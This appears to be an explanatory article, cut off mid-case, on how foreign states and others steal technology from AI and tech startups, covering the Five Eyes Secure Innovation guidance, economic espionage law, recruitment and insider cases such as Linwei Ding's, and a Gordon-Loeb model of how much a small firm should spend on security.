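# State Espionage Against AI and Technology Startups, and How Young Firms Can Protect Their Research

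## What state espionage against startups is, and where the guidance came from

State espionage is the secret or deceptive collection of information by a government, or by people and firms acting for its benefit. The familiar targets are ministries, armies and arms makers, but security agencies now warn young technology companies too, because a firm of a dozen people can own a technology that a foreign state lacks. The British government has published security advice for these companies, called Secure Innovation, since 2021, and the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand now publish their own versions.

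An invented startup (the example company) shows what there is to steal. It has 15 staff and an AI model of 7 billion parameters that designs proteins. The easiest thing to steal is the file of model weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who has the file can run the model. At two bytes per number, it is about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The company also owns the training data, the source code, and laboratory results showing which of the designed proteins worked. Its staff have know-how, meaning what they know about making the technology work, including everything they tried that failed. Much of this is not written down. A rival would also learn whom to call and what price to beat from the customer list and next year's plans, though these contain no science.

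Official lists of targets look much the same. *Safeguarding Academia* (2025), advice to universities from the US government's National Counterintelligence and Security Center ("the US counterintelligence center"), names unpublished results, proprietary techniques, practical expertise, prototypes, passwords and customer data. The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the part of MI5 that advises on physical and personnel security, also includes people and premises. No small firm can protect all of these equally well, so NPSA's booklet for founders, *Secure Innovation* (2023), focuses on critical assets, the few things whose loss would end or cripple the company. For the example company, those are probably the weights and the laboratory data, but not the customer list, which it could survive losing.

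### Espionage, theft and the law

A trade secret is information that has value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A startup's model weights may therefore not legally count as a trade secret if the company left them in an open folder before they were stolen.

Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, economic espionage is a separate crime from ordinary trade secret theft. It means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, "instrumentality" or agent. Copying, photographing, downloading and emailing all count, as do attempts, conspiracies and knowingly buying stolen material. An individual faces up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine. An organisation faces a fine of up to $10 million or three times the secret's value to the organisation, whichever is greater.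 Ordinary trade secret theft carries a maximum sentence of 10 years. It doesn't have to involve a foreign state, but prosecutors must prove that the thief meant to benefit somebody other than the owner and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner.

The foreign beneficiary can be a company rather than a spy service. The U.S. Code's definition of a foreign instrumentality includes any company that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates. An employee who sold the example company's weights to a state-owned drug maker, knowing who the buyer was, could therefore commit economic espionage.

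Such an employee is an insider, meaning anyone with authorised access (an employee, contractor, founder or supplier) who misuses it or is used by others. Espionage covers more than the crime of economic espionage, partly because it includes people who are used by others. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Safeguarding Our Data, Intellectual Property, and Technology from Non-traditional Collectors* (2026) describes academics, students and business people who acquire technology in support of a foreign government's goals although no intelligence service has tasked, trained or paid them. Some do it unwittingly, and some are US citizens. An unwitting collector lacks the knowledge or intent that economic espionage requires, so when a company loses its technology this way, there may be nobody to convict of that crime.

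NPSA and its American counterpart both distinguish state actors from competitors, who want a commercial advantage, and from criminals, who want money. A suspect's nationality does not show which of these was behind a theft. In December 2020 the Netherlands expelled two alleged Russian intelligence officers who had reportedly built a network of contacts in the Dutch high-tech sector, a classic case of state espionage. The same year, the FBI arrested a Russian man over an attempt to pay a Tesla employee to install malware. The reported plan was to steal data and demand a ransom, and NPSA treats the case as crime.

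It is harder to tell whether theft by a competitor is state espionage. The Chinese wind turbine maker Sinovel recruited an employee of a US company to copy the source code of the US company's turbine control system, and a US court convicted Sinovel of trade secret theft. (NPSA dates the conviction to 2011, but the Reuters report it cites is from January 2018.) The conviction doesn't establish whether the Chinese state was involved. When the state owns the competitor, there is little distinction between commercial theft and state espionage. According to NPSA's *The Threat*, two Chinese state-owned enterprises set up joint ventures with Bombardier, Kawasaki, Siemens and Alstom. Within three years, Chinese firms were allegedly building high-speed trains with their partners' technology, and they now sell it abroad, although they had allegedly agreed to use it only inside China. This can be accurately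 described both as a broken licence and as a state acquiring an industry.

### Motives and accused states

According to NPSA, a state may steal from a startup to catch up technologically without doing the research, to gain a military advantage, or to repress its own people and prevent dissent. The first motive fits the example company well, and the second fits to the extent that protein design has military uses. Repression is a likelier motive for stealing from a firm that makes face recognition or software for sifting messages, and in that case NPSA warns the founder that the company's reputation could suffer.

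Officials accuse China more often than any other state. In October 2023 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said that China had long targeted businesses with "a web of techniques all at once", including hacking, human spies and innocuous-looking investments (Taipei Times, 2023). At the same event Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, described a sharp rise in attempts by states to steal competitive advantage, but named no state (The Record, *Five Eyes intelligence chiefs warn of ‘sharp rise’ in commercial espionage*, 2023). He named China a year later. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused China of stealing from US AI laboratories on an industrial scale, which China denied (Devdiscourse, *AI Espionage Allegations Strain US-China Relations*).

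The 2026 bulletin on non-traditional collectors covers Russia and Iran as well as China. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that China and Iran may require, reward or pressure citizens who study or work abroad to report on their research or acquire technology. Russia, which is under sanctions, uses nationals of third countries to get what it cannot buy openly. In one of the center's cases, two Russians pleaded guilty in 2024 to buying aviation components in the United States and falsely naming countries such as Turkey as the destination. They paid for the goods and took no secrets from American companies, but they broke export controls.

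China rejects the accusations. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for its embassy in Washington, called them "groundless allegations and smears" and said that Beijing was committed to protecting intellectual property. In the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, Mao Ning of the foreign ministry accused the United States of eavesdropping all over the world, including on its own allies. American officials would answer that spying on governments differs from stealing for the benefit of companies. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made that distinction in a 2015 agreement that neither government would carry out or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property to give its companies a competitive advantage. The agreement did not cover spying for other purposes.

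The public evidence leaves no serious doubt that people steal technology and take it to China, but it is weaker on whether the Chinese state directs them. In 2025 an engineer with US and Chinese citizenship pleaded guilty to stealing an employer's most important trade secrets to benefit the Chinese government, having moved thousands of files on missile detection and related technology to personal devices. Investigators found that the engineer had applied to Chinese talent programs with proposals for military technology. Because the engineer chose to apply, the case is better evidence of what Beijing was known to welcome than of what it ordered. The often-repeated figure of more than 1,000 FBI cases, which The Record traces to a US counterintelligence chief in 2020, counts investigations "associated with China", not convictions or findings that the state was involved.

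### The seven routes

The five governments agree on a list of ways in which a state-backed or other hostile actor could get at a company's technology. It appears in NZSIS's *Five Principles to Secure Innovation* (NZSIS is New Zealand's security intelligence service), and the archived American page, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Secure Innovation*, adds a line of explanation to each. In plain terms:

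- Insiders: somebody with legitimate access takes the material, or helps an outsider to take it.
- Cyber: an attacker breaks in through poorly secured computers and accounts.
- Physical access: somebody gets into the building and removes or copies a device, sample or document.
- International travel: staff take laptops and knowledge to places where hostile actors can operate more easily than at home.
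- Investment: an investor uses a stake, or the prospect of one, to gain access to the company and influence over it.
- Overseas jurisdictions: a company that expands abroad comes under foreign laws and business practices that put its data at risk.
- Supply chain: a careless or malicious supplier gives an attacker a way into its customers.

Real schemes combine these methods. A professor at Harbin Engineering University set up an American business, recruited insiders at a US technology company and created a joint venture, all to obtain marine technology that China had marked as important. In 2020 a US court found the professor guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets. Unlike burglary or hacking, the use of investment or overseas jurisdictions can be lawful at every step in the place where that step happens. Distillation, another threat to AI companies, doesn't fit the list well. It means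 training one AI model on the outputs of another, which is legitimate in itself, but a rival can do it covertly, against the owner's terms, while posing as an ordinary customer.

### How the guidance came about

Secure Innovation began as a British project. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, which NPSA has since replaced, launched it on 12 May 2021 at the NCSC's CYBERUK conference, according to the NCSC's *British tech startups offered help to keep innovations secure*. The two agencies consulted emerging technology companies while writing it. They aimed it at founders and chief executives, and it covered threats from states, competitors and criminals from the start.

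The international version grew out of a meeting in California in October 2023. The heads of the domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes, the five countries' intelligence alliance, appeared together in public for the first time at an event hosted by Stanford University's Hoover Institution. NZSIS's *Five Eyes summit promotes secure innovation* (2023) lists them: Mike Burgess of Australia, David Vigneault of Canada, Andrew Hampton of New Zealand, Wray and McCallum. McCallum said the contest was sharpest in artificial intelligence, quantum computing and synthetic biology, two of which are the example company's fields. NPSA's *Five Eyes launches the Five Principles of Secure Innovation* gives no figure for the "sharp rise" in theft that prompted the meeting.

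The agencies released five principles there, and Britain published an updated version of its guidance alongside them. The principles are short:

1. Know the threats: understand how state-backed and other hostile actors could try to get hold of your technology.
2. Secure your environment: give somebody on the board responsibility for security, work out which assets are critical, and reduce the risks to them.
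3. Secure your products: build security in from the start, and actively manage your intellectual property and expertise.
4. Secure your partnerships: check investors, suppliers and collaborators, choose what to share with them, and write protections into the contracts.
5. Secure your growth: deal with the new risks that come with foreign markets and a larger workforce.

None of this was new to security professionals. Hampton said the principles broadly matched advice New Zealand's agencies already gave. The five governments gained consistency, which helps a company with offices or investors in more than one of the countries.

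Full national versions followed on 28 October 2024, with each country writing its own text around the shared principles. By then more than 500 British companies had used an online tool to draw up their own action plans, according to the National Cyber Security Centre's *Five Eyes launch shared security advice campaign for tech startups*. Britain has since offered part-funded security reviews to up to 500 early-stage companies, according to NPSA's *Secure Innovation* page as of April 2026.

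The initials NCSC refer to different bodies in these documents. Britain's NCSC is the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ (here "the UK cyber centre"). The American NCSC is the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which coordinates the government's work against foreign spies and issued the US version of the guidance. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that country's version with the security intelligence service, according to NZSIS's *Secure Innovation*.

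The American web pages from 2024 now carry a notice that nobody updates them and that some links may fail. They were archived while the future of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center was uncertain. Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025) reported that the center's parent, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), was considering a plan to shrink or close it. The center was still operating in September 2026, with a director and a new website. Its *Resources* page there again lists the October 2024 guidance for companies and investors, along with newer bulletins, including one the center issued with Canadian and other US partners in September 2025. In ODNI's *U.S. and Canadian Intelligence Partners Issue Guidance to Protect Western Tech Startups* (2025), the center's acting director warned founders about international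 pitch competitions whose organisers have ties to the Chinese government or the Communist Party.

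## Why young technology firms are easier to steal from

Nobody has measured how much easier startups are to steal from than large firms. The view that they are easier targets is based mostly on how small companies work and what security specialists have seen of them, and partly on economics. Police statistics support this view less than they first appear to.

### How small companies work

The example company has a single product, so anyone who copied its weights and laboratory results would have most of what its investors are paying for. The 14 gigabytes of weights would take about 20 minutes to send over an office connection that uploads 100 megabits a second. A thief who copied one project's files from a large drug maker would get only one of its hundreds of research projects, and the firm would still have its patents, factories and regulatory approvals. The large firm would also have a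 better chance of surviving the theft, since it could undercut the copy or sue over it. A startup that sued a foreign state-owned company would probably run out of money before the case ended.

Just as few people hold the know-how. At the example company, perhaps three people know why the model is designed as it is and which experiments failed. That makes each of them very valuable to a rival. It also protects the company a little, because a thief who has the weights but not the help of any of the three can run the model but may struggle to build the next one.

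Hardly any startups employ someone to manage security. A security manager costs about the same whether the company has 15 staff or 1,500. At an illustrative salary of £80,000, that is about £5,300 per employee at the smaller company and £53 at the larger one. So the work usually falls to whichever engineer set up the user accounts, who focuses on computer security. *Securing Innovation in an Epoch of Geopolitical Competition*, by Neil Ashdown and Natasha Buckley for the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that even organisations with an IT security function may have no procedures for threats that come through staff, suppliers or the building.

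Without a security team, staff also have nobody to report suspicions to. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), citing a New York Times investigation, describes a Google engineer who grew suspicious of a friendly stranger, told the company's security team, and later heard that the stranger was most likely a spy. An engineer at the example company with the same suspicion could only tell a colleague.

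Founders tend to hire former classmates and colleagues and rely on the trust they already share. Fifteen people who know each other well may notice that one of them is in trouble sooner than a personnel department would. But background checks feel insulting among friends and access limits feel petty, so everyone can open everything. Suppose each account at the example company has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others. If all 15 accounts can open the weights, the chance that at least one of them is compromised is 1 − 0.98^15, or about 26%. If only three can, it is about 6%. The company could make that change in an afternoon without distrusting anyone in particular.

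Startups also rent desks in shared buildings, where the landlord decides who else has a key, who cleans the rooms at night and who uses the Wi-Fi. Staff often work on their own laptops. The company can't see what else is on those machines, and employees who leave take whatever they downloaded with them. A company whose model weights are on several personal laptops will find it harder to show that it took the reasonable steps to keep them secret that trade secret law requires.

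Most startups have money for a year or two and must show progress before it runs out, so founders demonstrate the product to anyone who might buy it or invest in it, and put off work that customers won't see. Security is easy to put off because theft of information is hard to notice. The company still has its files, and the harm may appear three years later as a cheaper product from abroad. Ashdown and Buckley expect companies in such competitive fields to spend on security only when the cost of not doing so is "immediate and unavoidable".

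Finally, many founders don't believe that a foreign state would care about them. Most are probably right, since most startups will fail before anybody wants what they have. But that can change quickly. *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, David Feith's 2026 testimony to the US House Intelligence Committee, describes how a prototype that suddenly works, or a material that turns out to matter for missiles, can make an obscure company a target within about six months. Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, was arguing for government help, but his point about timing doesn't depend on it. General warnings are unlikely to change founders' minds. Ashdown and Buckley doubt that broad government statements about the importance of science change behaviour in companies without an established security function, and they suspect it may take some well-publicised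 company failures.

Small firms are easier to defend in some ways. A startup has fewer people for a spy to approach and no twenty-year-old servers. If it keeps its files with a large cloud provider, it also gets much of that provider's security. Google has a big security team, yet one of its engineers took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about its AI systems. Startups are more vulnerable mainly because one such theft could take nearly everything they have.

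### What the South Korean police figures show

According to Financial News' *Police Crack Down on Technology Leaks Threatening National Security* (2026), South Korea's national police uncovered 179 technology leak cases in 2025 and arrested 378 suspects. Small and medium-sized firms were the victims in 155 cases (87%) and large corporations in 24. Insiders such as executives and employees were responsible for 148 cases (83%).

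Nearly all Korean companies are small or medium-sized, and together they employ most of the country's workers, so most victims would be small firms even if thieves chose at random. The 87% therefore doesn't prove that small firms are easier targets. To show that size matters, the police would have to report cases per firm, per employee or, ideally, per valuable secret. Many of the small firms affected are also nothing like startups. Machinery was the largest field the police named, with 15 cases, followed by display manufacturing with 11. Information and communications had eight and biotechnology six.

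The figures are even weaker evidence about foreign states. Judging by the percentages the police give for destinations, technology went abroad in only 33 of the 179 cases. In the other 146, it would have stayed in Korea, presumably with a domestic competitor or in the insider's own new business. China was the destination in 18 of the overseas cases, Vietnam in four, and Indonesia and the United States in three each. A leak to a company in one of these countries may have nothing to do with that country's government.

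The police can count only the thefts that somebody notices, which further distorts the figures. Large firms with monitoring software may notice more of their losses than small ones, which would make 87% too low, but they may also prefer to settle quietly, which would make it too high. The share of insiders is probably inflated, because an employee who copies files leaves a name in the records and lives within reach of the police, unlike a hacker working from another country. Cases rose by 45.5% from 123 in 2024, but the police also ran a special 100-day operation against overseas leaks in 2025, and they attribute the results to better investigation.

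In one case, a company's former chief executive and two other people allegedly sent its fuel cell drawings to overseas investors and took a sample cell out of the country. At a large corporation, a chief executive would probably have needed other people's help to get both the drawings and the device.

### How much should a startup spend?

A founder who knows all this may still spend little on security, and may be acting sensibly. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland set out the standard way to think about it in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). Their model has four quantities. L is the money the company loses if a theft succeeds. The vulnerability, v, is the probability of a successful theft if the company spends nothing extra on security. The company's spending is z, and S(z,v) is the probability of theft that remains after the spending.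 The company should choose z to maximise

[v − S(z,v)]L − z

which is the reduction in expected loss minus the cost of achieving it. To get a number, one must assume how quickly spending reduces the risk. One of the formulas Gordon and Loeb used is

S(z,v) = v/(az + 1)^b

where a and b describe how effective the spending is.

For the example company, we use illustrative values of L = £4 million, v = 0.25, a = 0.00001 per pound and b = 1. Spending £100,000 halves the risk, £200,000 cuts it to a third and £300,000 cuts it to a quarter, so each further pound reduces the risk by less. If the company has already spent z pounds, an extra pound reduces the expected loss by avL/(az + 1)^2. The company should stop when that reduction falls to £1, which happens when az + 1 equals the square root of avL. Since avL is 10, and its square root is about 3.16, the best spend is about £216,000.

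| Spending | Remaining risk | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £0 | 25% | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 |
| £30,000 | 19% | £769,000 | £799,000 |
| £100,000 | 12.5% | £500,000 | £600,000 |
| £216,000 | 8% | £316,000 | £532,000 |
| £607,000 | 3.5% | £141,000 | £748,000 |

The first money a company spends on security brings the largest return per pound. Spending £30,000 lowers the expected loss by about £231,000, or nearly £8 for every pound spent. Raising spending from £100,000 to £216,000 still pays, but it leaves the company only about £68,000 better off overall. A founder who can't afford £216,000 can therefore still benefit from spending a smaller amount.

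The best spend also depends heavily on the founder's beliefs. If the founder thinks no state or competitor is interested and puts v at 2% instead of 25%, the first pound of spending reduces the expected loss by only 80 pence, so the best spend is zero. The chance of ordinary business failure also lowers the best spend, because a company that is going to collapse anyway loses little when somebody copies its model. If the founders give themselves an even chance of surviving, the loss they should plan for is closer to £2 million, and the best spend falls to about £124,000.

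The calculations so far include only the company's own loss, but others also lose when a foreign state acquires the technology. Taxpayers may have paid for the research through grants, and a partner may have lent confidential data. Other domestic firms will have to compete with the copy, and if the technology has military uses, the armed forces may one day face it. Suppose that the total loss to society is £20 million, made up of the company's £4 million and £16 million that falls on others. Then avL is 50, and the best spend for society is about £607,000, nearly three times the £216,000 that is best for the company. Spending the extra £391,000 would reduce the company's expected loss by only £175,000, but it would reduce society's total expected loss by about £874,000.

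In 2015, Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended the model to include externalities, which are costs that fall on outsiders. Their work implies that even a perfectly rational startup will underspend on security when others bear much of the loss. Telling its founders to take security more seriously won't fix that, because they would be paying to protect other people. Someone else has to help pay for security, or the law has to make the company bear more of the loss.

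The £20 million figure can be disputed, because part of what a company loses through theft is a gain to somebody else, such as the thief or customers who can now buy a cheaper product. If those gains counted, the loss to society could be smaller than the loss to the company, and the company might even be spending too much on security. The argument that companies underspend is strongest from the viewpoint of one country, whose government doesn't count a foreign rival's gain as a benefit.

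#### The 37% rule and its exceptions

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for the two families of risk formula they examined, the best spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 36.8%, of the expected loss. The example company's expected loss without extra spending is £1 million, so its ceiling is about £368,000. With b = 1, the ceiling falls to a quarter of the expected loss, or £250,000, and the £216,000 is below that too.

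The 37% ceiling doesn't hold for every reasonable formula, though people often quote it as a general rule. Gordon and Loeb left that question open. In 2006 Jan Willemson constructed a counterexample in which the best spend reaches 50% of the expected loss, and showed that under slightly looser assumptions it can come close to 100%. The same year, Kjell Hausken published other formulas that break the ceiling. For example, suppose spending z leaves a risk of v(1 − az)^2, so that spending 1/a removes the risk entirely. When avL = 1, the best spend is half the expected loss.

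Yuliy Baryshnikov later proved that the ceiling does hold if each extra pound removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the pound before it. Ordinary precautions against ordinary thieves probably meet that condition, since a company does the cheap and effective things first. The condition is less likely to hold against a state. A patient intelligence service that can't get into the cloud account may try the supplier or the departing engineer, so protection may achieve little until the last gap is closed. In that case £30,000 would buy much less protection than the table suggests, and the right sum could be above the 37% ceiling.

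The model also covers only a single period and assumes that the attacker doesn't respond to what the defender does. Its results are very sensitive to a, which has no good measurement in startups. The best spend falls to zero if security spending is ten times less effective than the example assumes, and to £90,000 if it is ten times more effective, because less spending then provides enough protection. The £216,000 figure is therefore too uncertain to use as a budget. The more dependable results are that early spending tends to be worth more than later spending, and that a company has no financial reason to cover losses that fall on other people.

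### A protection system built for government secrets

If outsiders bear much of the loss, it makes sense for the government to supply some of the protection. Western governments have long done this, but mostly for their own secrets and for cleared contractors, the companies they allow to handle classified information. In the United States, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversees these contractors and collects their reports of suspicious approaches, and its yearly counts cover cleared contractors and universities. A startup with no classified work normally falls outside this arrangement, so it may have no official contact even if it owns something a foreign army would want.

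Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee much the same on 21 July 2026, at a hearing on threats to the United States 25 years after the 11 September attacks. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, as saying that counterintelligence had "lagged way behind". McMaster said the long campaign against terrorism had drawn away people and money that could have tracked Chinese efforts to place spies in American firms. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said many US states were badly equipped to track such spying.

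The witnesses were talking mainly about the large AI laboratories. Startups are in a worse position, because officials at least know that the large laboratories matter. Feith, in testimony to the same committee, said that Washington has no systematic way to notice when a small company becomes strategically important, a stage Feith calls the "counterintelligence threshold". Too often the government finds out because the company wins a defence contract, happens to meet the right official or has already suffered an intrusion. Feith proposes giving companies past this threshold a named counterintelligence contact, better information about threats, voluntary security assessments and help in judging foreign investors. Companies would take on stricter duties only if they accepted classified information or sensitive government contracts.

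That would suit the example company, which needs someone to call and can't handle a contractor's paperwork. The hard part is deciding which companies qualify. Feith gives examples of companies crossing the threshold, but no test that an official could apply to thousands of startups. A government list of the companies that matter most would also be a target for spies. And some founders won't want the help. Ashdown and Buckley report that people at some of the institutions officials are trying to protect oppose working with government.

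#### What the US government has offered companies

The main official promise of help for AI companies is one paragraph in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. Most of the memorandum concerns the government's own use of AI. In section 4(c), Trump gave the heads of the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence community and the National Security Agency 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The partnerships may include shared intelligence about threats, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, help with vetting staff, better security for data centres, and technical support of the kind defence contractors receive. The paragraph specifically mentions protection against malicious distillation.

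This change extends to AI companies some of what cleared contractors already get, but it is limited. The partnerships are for "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies", and a 15-person company with a 7-billion-parameter model probably would not qualify, even if its protein work is excellent. The list of benefits begins with "may include", so agencies don't have to offer any particular one, and the memorandum gives companies no right to demand help. According to Defense One, the White House had told the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect quantum research from foreign spies, but as of July it had set up no comparable counterintelligence framework for AI.

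While promising this help, the Trump administration disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, according to six people cited in a New York Times investigation of 2 December 2026, as reported by IANS. The Justice and Commerce Departments had set up the force in early 2023, under President Biden, to stop hostile states from acquiring advanced technology by theft or illegal export. It had charged 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. The newspaper, which drew on court records and more than 20 interviews, also reported that foreign spies were approaching leading AI companies more often and more aggressively. It named China, Russia and Persian Gulf states among the powers involved.

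A White House official answered that the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American technology and research from foreign adversaries. In the remarks IANS quotes, the official did not say whether the strike force still existed. Prosecutors can still bring such cases without it. In January 2026 a jury convicted the Google engineer of economic espionage, though the charges were first brought in 2024, when the strike force was active. Twenty-five cases in about two years was few for a country with thousands of technology startups, and a conviction doesn't return a stolen secret. A small company that calls a specialised team can reach prosecutors and export officials who already know the subject. People outside the government can't easily tell how much of that expertise remains.

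On 5 November 2026, the Justice Department announced the Super Intelligence Task Force ("super intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI), partly to guard against foreign states and criminals misusing advanced AI. The task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and is the department's main link to the White House's own Super Intelligence Force, according to Dille (2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Stanciuc (2026, *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*) reports that it has also absorbed the unit that sues US states over their AI laws.

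The new task force therefore does not directly replace the strike force, which dealt with advanced technology more broadly. A startup that makes quantum sensors, for example, may gain nothing from a task force that deals with AI. Much of the task force's work also concerns what companies do with AI rather than what others do to them. On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) issued guidance on how prosecutors will judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Stephen Weiss, one of the task force's chairs, urged companies to limit what AI agents may do, monitor their effects and welcome independent testing. The nine-page memo adds no new legal regime, and Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the department disclaims any wish to be a "general regulator" of AI. The memo still gives startups another document to read, mostly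 about their own conduct.

Military investigators say they are helping firms guard against foreign spies, but some executives complain that the help is often one-sided, according to *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A small company has little time to spare for this. If a founder spends a day reporting a suspicious approach and hears nothing back, the company probably won't report the next one.

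Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of leading AI laboratories as a national responsibility instead of leaving it to each company as a business decision. The Gordon-Loeb example supports them, since a company that decides for itself will ignore the £16 million that others stand to lose. But the example supports helping startups at least as strongly. A large laboratory can pay for the security that is worthwhile to it, so the government need only cover the rest, whereas a startup often can't afford even security that would pay for itself.

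Britain has done more to help small companies, with guidance written for founders and part-funded security reviews. Ashdown and Buckley welcome this but observe that it "still leaves the onus on companies", and they expect demand for advice to outgrow what the government can supply. They would like companies to organise some of the protection jointly, by sharing information and bringing together firms that specialise in different kinds of security. That would help spread the fixed cost that makes security so expensive for small firms. If ten companies of 15 people shared one security manager at £80,000, each would pay £8,000, or about £530 per employee. However, the companies, some of which may be competitors, would have to trust the same person with their weaknesses.

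## How people are recruited, planted or tempted, and how to guard against it

Insiders were behind 83% of the technology leaks that the South Korean police uncovered in 2025. A foreign state can recruit an employee, get its own worker hired under a false name, or advertise rewards and wait for somebody to come forward. Background checks help mainly against workers using false names. They do little about an honest employee who is recruited or tempted years after being hired, so a company also has to limit what each person can access and make it easy for colleagues to report concerns.

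### From first contact to regular requests

US prosecutors documented one recruitment almost from the start. In March 2017 an official at an aeronautics university in Nanjing invited an engineer from GE Aviation, the American jet engine maker, to give a talk. The engineer's host in China, Xu Yanjun, used a false name and claimed to work for a science association, but he was an officer of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy service. The engineer received $3,500 for the trip. Some months later Xu asked for design information, and then for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop. By then the engineer was helping the FBI, and GE was supplying documents it could safely give away. Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018 when he came to meet the engineer, and a US court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022.

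Recruiters can easily find the right person when people list their projects on LinkedIn. Ken McCallum of MI5 said in 2023 that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. At the example company, the author list of a single paper might identify the three people who understand the model. Describing their work more vaguely achieves little, because a startup needs investors and future employees to know how good its scientists are.

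The first message to an engineer usually looks like a welcome offer, perhaps from a headhunter or a consultancy that pays for short reports. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in the United States in 2020 to working for Chinese intelligence, advertised jobs at a fake consultancy and received more than 400 CVs, mostly from American military and government staff. Talent programmes recruit more openly, with the Chinese state offering salaries, research money and laboratory space to people who bring knowledge from abroad. NPSA describes an employee of a US agrochemical company who allegedly discussed jobs with Chinese officials for two years and hinted in interviews that he could reproduce his employer's technology.

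A company can require approval for outside paid work, including talks and consulting, and ask staff to report anyone who offers money for details of its technology. It shouldn't ask them to report ordinary job offers, because hardly anyone thinking of leaving would comply, and staff who regularly break one security rule will take the others less seriously.

Once an employee has accepted money, the requests grow. The early ones are harmless, so each later one seems a small step, and an employee who realises what is happening may fear being fired for admitting to the first payment. Reporting without blame matters most at this point. NPSA advises companies to make reporting routine, handle concerns sensitively and tell the people involved what came of them. A 2020 plot to install malware at Tesla failed because the employee the criminals tried to bribe reported it. A founder can reasonably overlook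 an undeclared fee for a talk, but not the sale of the model weights, and staff should know in advance what will be forgiven.

### Romantic approaches to AI staff

The Google engineer who reported a friendly stranger in 2026 had met her at a gym in New York. She claimed to come from a small Californian town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. IANS, citing the New York Times, reports that a second person confirmed his account and that a member of Google's security team thought suspected honey traps had nearly doubled in a year. This is one person's estimate, and some of the rise may come from better reporting, since staff report more strangers just after a briefing on honey traps.

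Senior people may be targets too. In November 2026 three House committee chairmen described a woman as a "publicly reported" Chinese intelligence asset. According to the same account, she had an affair with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia. China's foreign ministry called the allegation unsubstantiated, and Huang told the committees in writing that he did not believe she was a spy.

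Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave staff advice during the year, such as avoiding strangers at industry events and not drinking alone in hotel bars. Some companies discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), drawing partly on the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's briefings cite old Russian attempts to entrap American diplomats by sending women with champagne to their hotel rooms, and later by trying men as well. The leading laboratories also expect staff to use privacy screens on public transport and wipe whiteboards before the cleaners arrive.

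The screens and whiteboards cost almost nothing, and a startup can copy both. Most of the other measures suit large companies better. Founders go to industry events to meet strangers, and keeping single men at home punishes them for something that married colleagues may also do. A small company could instead ask staff to mention any new acquaintance, romantic or otherwise, who keeps bringing up the details of their work. Some people will be too embarrassed to tell their manager, particularly once a relationship has begun, so they should be able to tell someone else.

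### Linwei Ding and Google's data centre secrets

Linwei Ding may have started copying files before anyone made him an offer. Google hired him in 2019 to write software that helps graphics chips run AI systems efficiently, so he had good reason to open files about its data centres. He began copying them to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). He copied their contents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. Google logged file transfers, but a new PDF was presumably harder to recognise than the confidential original.

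The uploads continued until 2 May 2023. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The more commonly cited figure of 2,000 pages probably covers only the material containing the trade secrets in the charges.

The first email that prosecutors cite from a Chinese employer reached Ding three weeks after his first upload. Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a startup, offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. He went to China in late October 2022, stayed nearly five months and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, to build software that manages large groups of AI chips. An affiliate of MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup programme,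 agreed to invest for a 7% stake. That November Ding sent a Zhisuan chat group a document that mentioned Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

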